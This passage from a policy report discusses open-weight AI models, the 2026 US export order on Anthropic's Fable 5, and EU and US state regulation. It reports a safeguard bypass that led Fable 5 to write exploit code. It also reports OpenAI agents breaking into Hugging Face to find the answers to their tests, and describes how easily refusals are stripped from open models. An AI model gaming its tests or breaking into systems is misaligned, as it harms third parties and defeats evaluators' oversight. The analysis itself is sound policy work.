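According to several accounts cited in The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, this was the first US export control on specific AI models. Earlier controls covered chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Most of what is known about it therefore comes from Anthropic, which opposed it.

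According to the company, the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. It argued that a recall on such grounds would halt all new releases of frontier models if governments applied the same standard to everyone.

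On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had worked with the government to address the risks, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several changes the company made at the same time, perhaps in exchange. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick warnings about serious ways around those safeguards.

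A government that buys hosted AI risks having another government switch off the service within hours, over a dispute in which the buyer has no part. When this happened to Anthropic's foreign customers, they had broken no rule and could only wait while the company and Washington negotiated, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

The case is only a limited argument for open weights. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message in Willison's log included an instruction to switch to one of them, Opus 4.8. Nobody could have downloaded Fable 5 beforehand, because Anthropic had never published its weights. The realistic alternative was a weaker open-weight model, so customers had to weigh uninterrupted service against capability.

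The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access without borders. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its own new model as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats both announcements, and Rio's, as responses to the order, but large models can't be trained overnight, so the order probably affected only their timing and marketing. The policy analyst Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin (Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026)). American executives worried that the order would undercut Washington's programme for selling American AI abroad, according to Politico reporting cited by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

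### Why defenders want their own copy

A host's own rules can also cut off a customer. When Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2 in July 2026, the intruders it was investigating were OpenAI's agents. They had broken in to look for the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had set them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). OpenAI had turned off its models' refusals to do this kind of work for the tests.

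Cyber Resilience's *What OpenAI’s AI agent attack on Hugging Face means for defenders* recounts that Hugging Face had recorded about 17,000 actions by the attackers. To analyse them, its staff had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, but the commercial models could not distinguish a defender examining an attack from an attacker preparing one. Using GLM 5.2 on its own machines, Hugging Face reconstructed the timeline, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys.

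Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, concluded that defenders need fast, wide access to open-weight models close to the frontier, and that applying to a closed provider for special access is no substitute. Ontinue's *What the OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Actually Tells Us About Agentic Security* notes that the incident gave Hugging Face a concrete case for a position it already held.

In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, blamed the lack of a verified way for incident responders to get past the guardrails of a hosted frontier model. Until providers offer one, she wants security teams to keep a vetted model on their own machines as a backup.

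Kelley's position fits the evidence better, because one incident cannot show that every defender needs open weights, and attackers can download the same files. But the June directive supports Wolf on one point, because vetted defenders lost Mythos 5, a model meant for them, on 12 June along with everyone else. A verified route would solve the problem of guardrails but would not protect anyone from an export order, so a national cybersecurity agency has good reason to keep a capable model of its own even if providers do what Kelley asks.

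### What a country still has to import

Hugging Face escaped its hosts' restrictions by using a Chinese model. That will often happen, because most capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that China is building a "digital Silk Road" by repeating with AI what it did with telephone networks.

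Her main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered the country $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it later had to split the next contract between ZTE and its Chinese rival Huawei. Leaving a supplier can be expensive for rich countries too. The US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and approved costs have since reached $4.98 billion.

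Sharma thinks free weights now do the job that cheap credit did then, by bringing in customers who will pay for everything around the model:

- **Chips.** In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model working on their hardware on the day of its release.
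- **Cloud.** Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud service. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it.
- **Skills.** Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. American firms run similar programmes, but each company teaches people to use its own tools.
- **The next release.** A country will fall behind unless the developer goes on publishing better models.

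The comparison with telephone networks is only partly convincing. As Sharma concedes, nobody can take back a downloaded file, and engineers can still move a Chinese model to American chips in days. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is, in her words, "a shopper", so she is forecasting a dependence that has not yet developed. If it did develop, the cost of switching would rise. Many African projects that aim for sovereignty already rely on American clouds, so dependence is not limited to Chinese suppliers.

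Download figures are not enough to weigh a model's benefits, since they do not show whether anyone would struggle to stop using it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to find out how people actually deploy Chinese models before acting.

### A less certain Chinese supply, and Mistral Large 4

The supply of new Chinese weights became less certain during 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai audience to encourage open source. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning their public release. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw a tiered policy emerging by August, in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a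 security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and are deployed abroad, but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published the same month, Vivek Chilukuri treats the proposal as a sign that China may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights.

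If the final rules keep the exception for APIs, foreign customers may be able to use the best Chinese models only through hosted services, without downloading them. A country that chose Chinese weights to avoid relying on an American host could end up relying on a Chinese one for newer models.

Europe has its own supplier of open-weight models. In late October 2026, the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. This gives EU governments a developer that is subject to EU law and whose future releases do not depend on a Chinese export licence. Large 4 also gives countries elsewhere a third source of large models, besides the United States and China, which improves their bargaining position with all three.

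However, running Large 4 still requires high-end chips, and Nvidia dominates that market. At one byte per parameter, the model needs about a terabyte of memory, so an organisation must link several of these chips to run it. European governments would also depend on one company, which could keep its next model closed. Large 4 is most useful to them as one of several models they know how to run.

### Questions to ask before adopting a model

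| Question | Open weights bring independence if | They only change the supplier if |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machines? | The government or a domestic host runs a complete copy | A foreign cloud runs it |
| Which chips can run the model? | Chips from at least two makers, preferably in different countries | Only one foreign maker's chips |
| What does the licence allow? | Any host may run and modify the model, including commercially | The developer's permission is necessary for large-scale use |
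| Who can maintain it? | Local staff can repair and fine-tune it | Only the supplier's engineers can |
| How hard is it to switch? | Staff have already moved a real task to another model family | Local data, tools and training fit only one family |
| What if no new version comes? | The current model will do for years, or a second supplier is ready | The service needs each new release from the same developer |

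A ministry can answer most of these questions with a rehearsal in which it cuts the system off from its supplier for a week, moves one real task to a model from another country, and records what fails and what the move costs. Few services will need to pass every test. An office that uses AI to draft press releases can manage for 18 days without its best model, and a hosted service will probably be cheaper. A hospital system or a cyber-defence team cannot wait that long, so it should have a model on its own machines and staff who have practised using that model.

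## Finding the duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. They apply mainly to the provider, the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. A developer's duties depend on whether the model is general-purpose, whether it reaches the EU market, whether its licence counts as free and open source, and whether it poses systemic risk.

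EU lawmakers amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. It changed the timetable for high-risk AI systems, but the law firm DLA Piper notes that the rules on general-purpose models stayed in place. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, now also has sole oversight of products that companies run on models they have published themselves.

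The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply the numbers developers need in several places where the Act is vague. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### Is it a general-purpose model?

Under the Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. As a working test, the Commission asks whether training the model took more than 10²³ FLOP, and whether the model can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10²³ FLOP.

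Where this test misclassifies a model, the Commission goes by what the model can do. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, while an unusually versatile model below the compute threshold is. Almost every well-known open-weight chat model counts as general-purpose. Microsoft withdrew its speech model VibeVoice over misuse, but the model probably falls outside these rules because the guidelines give text-to-speech as an example of a narrow task.

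### Does it reach the EU market?

Uploading a model's weights to a public repository that people in the EU can download from counts as placing the model on the EU market, even if it is free and the developer is based elsewhere. The Commission treats the uploader, not the repository, as the provider. The Act also requires the supply to be part of "a commercial activity", which probably excludes a hobbyist who shares a model for fun, but not a company that gives its weights away.

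If a developer supplies a model only outside the EU and another firm builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission regards the developer as the provider unless the developer has clearly excluded the EU. In that case, the firm that sells the product is the provider.

Even a model that a company keeps to itself may be in scope if the company needs it to provide a service to others or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. According to OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from this case to argue that companies cannot assume in-house models are out of scope. A developer that has run a model behind its own products for months may therefore already have a provider's duties when it publishes the weights.

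Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain a model to fix something they can no longer change, but they must disclose and justify the gap in compliance.

### Does its licence count as free and open source?

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture, use, capabilities and limitations. They do not have to publish the training data or training code, so the exemption can cover a model in the G7's "Open Weights" tier even though the G7 would not call it open source.

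The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or to pass the model on under the same terms. The Commission lists restrictions that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on redistribution
- an extra licence for anyone with more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

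Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users have to ask Meta for permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably fails too, since large hosting businesses need a separate agreement.

The guidelines are less clear about safety restrictions. In one paragraph, the Commission wants users to face no restrictions except on attribution and onward terms. A few paragraphs later, it allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. A ban on using the model to make biological weapons would surely be allowed, but it is harder to say whether a ban on all military use would be. The Commission also lets developers verify users before a download, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for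 example by country of origin.

To qualify for the exemption, the developer must not make money from access to the model, and the European Commission reads this condition broadly. A company loses the exemption if it charges commercial users while academics use the model free, if users have to buy support to get access, or if the model is available only through the company's own website with paid advertising. The same applies if the company requires personal data for access, unless it uses the data only to keep the model secure. A developer that used its download form to build a marketing list would therefore lose the exemption. A company can still give away the weights and sell optional support, tools or a premium version.

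### Which duties does the exemption lift?

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, including test results | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
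| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Notify the Commission; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

The Act's recitals justify the exemption by saying that open models help research and growth, and that publishing the weights with the accompanying information already provides a high level of transparency. The two duties on copyright and training content remain because nobody can tell from a file of weights which books went into it, or whether the developer respected authors who had opted out of AI training. In practice, providers may need the most pressure to meet these two duties. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official complained in March 2026 that larger providers were hesitant to share information, even through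 the mandatory data summary.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because transparency does not replace the extra duties that apply to them. Outsiders can study a published model, but they are not required to test it for dangerous abilities before release, and by the time they have studied it, anyone can have a copy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source developers must notify the Commission of such models and take steps to make them safe.

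### Does it pose systemic risk?

A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. For a language model, there is a simple approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time.

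DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on 15.6 trillion:

- DeepSeek-V3: 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 comes to a third of the threshold and Llama to nearly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and an error that large would not move either model across the threshold. Mistakenly using V3's total parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ and put it above the threshold. The guidelines give the short formula only for dense models. Their general rule is to multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, so the calculation for V3 uses its active parameters.

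This calculation covers only the main training run. The official count also includes the developer's later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. DeepSeek made its R1 reasoning model by training V3 further, and under the Commission's approach that training counts toward the same model's total. The count excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the compute used to train a stronger model from which the developer distilled this one.

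Kimi K3, from 2026, is a harder case because its total of 2.8 trillion parameters does not show how much compute was used to train it. If K3 had the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and the same amount of training text, its training compute would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. With half that share, it would be below. Compute may not matter much here anyway. According to AKE Group's *China* (2026), independent evaluators ranked K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, so it is hard to argue that its capabilities fall short of the most advanced models.

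A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training begins. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot rely on its safeguards in making this argument because, in the Commission's view, a model with dangerous abilities still poses systemic risk even if its safeguards are good. This position is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

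### When does fine-tuning make someone a provider?

The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission treats the modifier as the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

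| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| A modifier becomes a provider above | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training text needed to get there | 4.9 trillion tokens | 5.2 trillion tokens |
| Limit if the original compute were unknown | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Training text needed to get there | 150 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |

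A hospital group that fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens of medical notes would use about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of the amount that would make the group a provider. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. If a developer keeps its training compute secret, much lower fallback limits apply, so users who modify its model can become providers with less compute. For a model like V3, the limit would be about 33 times lower.

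A modifier's duties depend on the original model. Someone who modifies DeepSeek-V3 beyond the limit has to document only the changes, and has copyright and summary duties only for the new data. But if the modifier uses more than about 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the combined total exceeds 10²⁵, because the compute used to train the original model counts towards the new one's total. Someone who modifies Llama 3.1 405B beyond the limit takes on the systemic-risk duties immediately and has to notify the Commission.

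The one-third test does not catch the modification that causes the most concern, which is removing a model's safeguards. A person can strip the refusals out of Llama with little or no training, using far less than 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission could still call that person a provider, because the test is only an indicator and removing the safeguards arguably changes the systemic risk a great deal, but it has not done so. Volunteers who upload uncensored models under pseudonyms are also unlikely to write risk assessments.

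In its guidelines, the Commission shifts duties to the modifier after a very large change because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect on systemic risk. Removing refusals is inexpensive, common and easy to foresee, so by the same reasoning the original developer should probably include it in its own risk assessment before publishing the weights.

### Safety duties after the weights are public

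Most large providers show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission may reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code.

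**Monitoring.** Providers must keep assessing a model's risks after release, but a developer of open weights has no usage logs to study. The Code suggests safeguards before release, warnings to downstream users, and monitoring that does not depend on hosting the model, such as collecting user feedback, opening a channel for anonymous reports, and watching code repositories and public forums. This monitoring will detect common misuse, but probably not a careful criminal working offline.

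**Serious incidents.** Providers must report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights law. The AI Office also includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code, the first report is due 2 to 15 days after the provider learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm. A developer of open weights can therefore meet every deadline and still report only a fraction of the incidents, because it may not learn of the rest. Under the Code, it should look for incidents in press and police reports and make it easy for other firms to report them.

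**Security.** The Code requires developers to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish the weights, because anyone can download them after that. The duty still matters in the months before release, when a thief could get a model whose safety testing is incomplete.

**Safeguards.** The Code requires safeguards to withstand attacks, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, to a degree that depends on how the developer releases the model. This requirement goes further than the 2026 Paris Declaration, in which developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards. A published model's safeguards have to hold from the start, and a filter that users can switch off counts under the Code only if it still reduces the risk in practice.

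The Commission also comes closer than the Declaration to defining a model's lifecycle, which it says starts with the main training run and covers development, availability and use. Read literally, this definition means the developer's duties last as long as anyone uses a copy. Because the developer's measures only have to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate", it could reasonably do less for an old model that newer ones have surpassed.

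Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was on that first list, although most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Developers that have not signed still have the same legal duties.

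### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes powers designed to escalate. The Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks, but it can demand information, then evaluate a model itself, and then require the provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

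On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to MLex. Mätzler, who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models got additional questions about their safety duties. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission announced the requests on 1 September and linked them to the summer's AI incidents.

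The Commission did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). Some probably publish weights, since many Asian developers do, but the AI Office has not announced any action specifically about open models. In November, it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The Office has also opened a channel for firms that build on a general-purpose model to report the model's provider, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. This could be especially useful for open-weight models, because a firm that runs its own copy may notice a fault that the developer cannot see.

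The Office has few staff for this work. Its AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

### Objections to the threshold and the exemption

The most common complaint about the threshold is that compute is a poor measure of danger, and the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy". The two worked examples support the complaint. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute, yet the Act presumes systemic risk only for Llama. Distillation makes the problem worse, since a small model can gain abilities from a large one whose training compute does not count toward the small model's total.

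One argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Özcan and colleagues also still consider size a rough guide to capability. They found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A rule that treated all these models alike would be worse than a compute threshold. The Commission can also correct mistakes by accepting a provider's evidence that a large model is not among the most advanced, or by designating a smaller one as a systemic risk.

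Designation works much better for hosted models than for open-weight ones. When the Commission designates a model because of its capabilities, the provider takes on the safety duties only once it learns of the decision. If the weights are already public by then, the risk assessment comes too late to influence the release. A developer with a very capable model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore do the safety tests before publishing the weights. The Act also lets it sign up to the Code's safety commitments voluntarily.

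Checking providers' claims is also a problem. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Open weights help only partly, because they let anyone count a model's parameters but not the tokens used to train it.

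Critics disagree about whether the exemption is too wide or too narrow. It may be too wide because a foreign developer can offer a capable model across the EU without having a representative there or keeping a record of its tests for the authorities. The usual answer, that publication makes up for the missing paperwork, holds up well for the architecture but poorly for testing, because the weights do not show what the developer tested or what it found. A short public test report would close most of the gap and take little extra work for a developer that has already done the tests.

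A company that gives its model to almost everyone but charges a few giant firms loses the exemption. Others may find this too narrow, but the company has kept a commercial right that a true open-source developer gives up, and it loses only relief from documentation and from appointing a representative. If it can negotiate licences with the world's largest technology firms, it can afford both. The exemption also ends at systemic risk. That limit is harder on a university consortium that trains a very large model for the public good, because it faces the same safety duties as a rich company. The Act could reasonably give such a group help with the tests, but people could misuse its model as easily as a company's.

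## Finding the duties in the United States, China and elsewhere

The law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight from proprietary models, and it treats the EU's exemption as a notable exception. Outside the EU, the developer of an open-weight model therefore usually has to work out from each country's general rules what triggers a duty, who bears it, and how to meet it once anyone can download the model.

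### Three American state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on AI models, so the binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three have the same trigger. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a page in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the Californian law, which defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties.

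This threshold excludes most of the well-known open-weight models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. By the rough formula used for EU law, Llama 3.1 405B used about 38% of the threshold amount and DeepSeek-V3 about 3%. Kimi K3 may have used around 14%, though that figure depends on guesses about its design. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than a trillion active parameters to exceed the threshold, or fewer if its developer added a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI could be a large frontier developer because of its hosted models and still have no duties under these laws when it publishes a smaller model.

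New York originally planned to cover some smaller models too. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the first version included models into which a developer had distilled a stronger model's abilities at a cost of at least $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the New York State Senate's text no longer includes the distillation test. The older test would probably have covered more of the capable open-weight models, but a regulator would have had to find out how a model was trained and what that cost, which an outsider cannot determine from the weights.

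The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in how much outside checking they require.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it happened | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Disclosure statement from large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
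| Yearly outside audit of large developers | None | None | From 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figures for Illinois's penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three states require an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury to be reported to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

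### Publishing a model that is over the threshold

Suppose a large American company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights. None of the definitions distinguishes between open and closed models. New York exempts its universities' academic research and a state computing consortium, but not open weights. "Deploy" means making the model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which closely matches uploading the weights to Hugging Face.

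Before the upload, the company must have published a safety framework. It must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It must also explain what the company does about such risks and how it considers them when deciding whether to deploy. The framework must cover security against theft, but only for "unreleased" weights.

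By the time it uploads the model, the company must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use, a summary of the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. An ordinary model card can serve as this report. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only the basic facts.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts. In New York, a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency.

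These documents could tell the public a good deal, but each company sets its own limits. If a company's framework promises never to publish weights that give expert-level help with biological weapons, New York can fine the company for breaking that promise. A rival with a vaguer framework makes fewer specific promises that it could be fined for breaking. The laws therefore give a cautious company some reason to promise less, although a framework with very little detail would attract criticism and might not cover the required topics.

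Developers often argue that a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools, is small. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk should affect how they make this argument, because it excludes information that people can find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to textbooks and websites, but it cannot use this exclusion merely because a competitor's open-weight model already gives the same answer. If it could, developers could use each release to justify the next.

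### Reporting what happens to downloaded copies

The incident rules fit open weights less well. One kind of critical incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury. A fully open licence lets anyone modify the weights, so removing the safeguards is presumably authorised. The resulting harm could still be reportable if it were large enough to count as a catastrophe, or if the model escaped human control and hurt someone. A developer whose licence forbids removing safeguards might have to report some smaller cases that a developer with a permissive licence would not.

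Hochul addressed this kind of problem in the memo that accompanied her signature in December 2025. She wrote, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that a report about a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amended act does not include that sentence. Large developers can still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and the reporting deadline runs only from when the developer knows enough to believe an incident has happened. In practice, a developer can report what it knows and amend the report later.

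The Californian and New York laws mostly do not cover someone who modifies another company's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used the required amount of compute. Illinois's definition is less clear. It refers to training a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run, so the definition could arguably cover a firm that fine-tuned somebody else's frontier model. Illinois officials should rule this out, because it would be odd for the law to cover a clinic that had spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning.

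The rules may also change soon. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, after hearing from the open-source community and others. The legislature has acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, could become dangerous enough to need another law. But President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Developers still have to comply with a state law until a court or Congress sets it aside.

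### Federal encouragement and a private rulebook

Federal policy favours open weights. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists support for open-source AI among the aims of the plan that the White House published in July 2025. The plan itself leaves developers to choose between open and closed release, but calls for a supportive environment for open models. It recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping smaller businesses adopt open models.

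Part of the motive is foreign policy, as officials hope that other countries will build on American models, and open weights address some of those countries' concerns. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, linked open weights to sovereignty, privacy and customisation when he spoke to Asian and Pacific ministers in 2025. The AI Action Plan created no exemption from state law and no duty to publish anything.

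In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and that the tests used to make that decision may be classified. The government does not plan to publish the framework.

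In August, officials told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt for now but might be included later, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, who cited unnamed sources. The reasons for the exemption are not public. A review before release would be more useful for open weights than for hosted models, because the government cannot ask for a correction after open weights are released. But a slow or secretive review could discourage the American open releases that the Action Plan is meant to promote.

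The secrecy makes planning difficult. A company preparing a release for next spring cannot look up the threshold or check in a public document whether the exemption still applies. Officials defend the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the framework is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is sensible, because an attacker would learn very little from a published list of exempt releases.

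### Export law and published weights

American export controls apply to technology as well as physical goods, so posting a file online could in principle be an export to every country at once. But the Export Administration Regulations exclude unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example on a public website. An open-weight release under a permissive licence fits this description, so the developer normally does not need an export licence. The case for the exclusion is weaker if the model's licence forbids redistribution, even if anyone can download the files.

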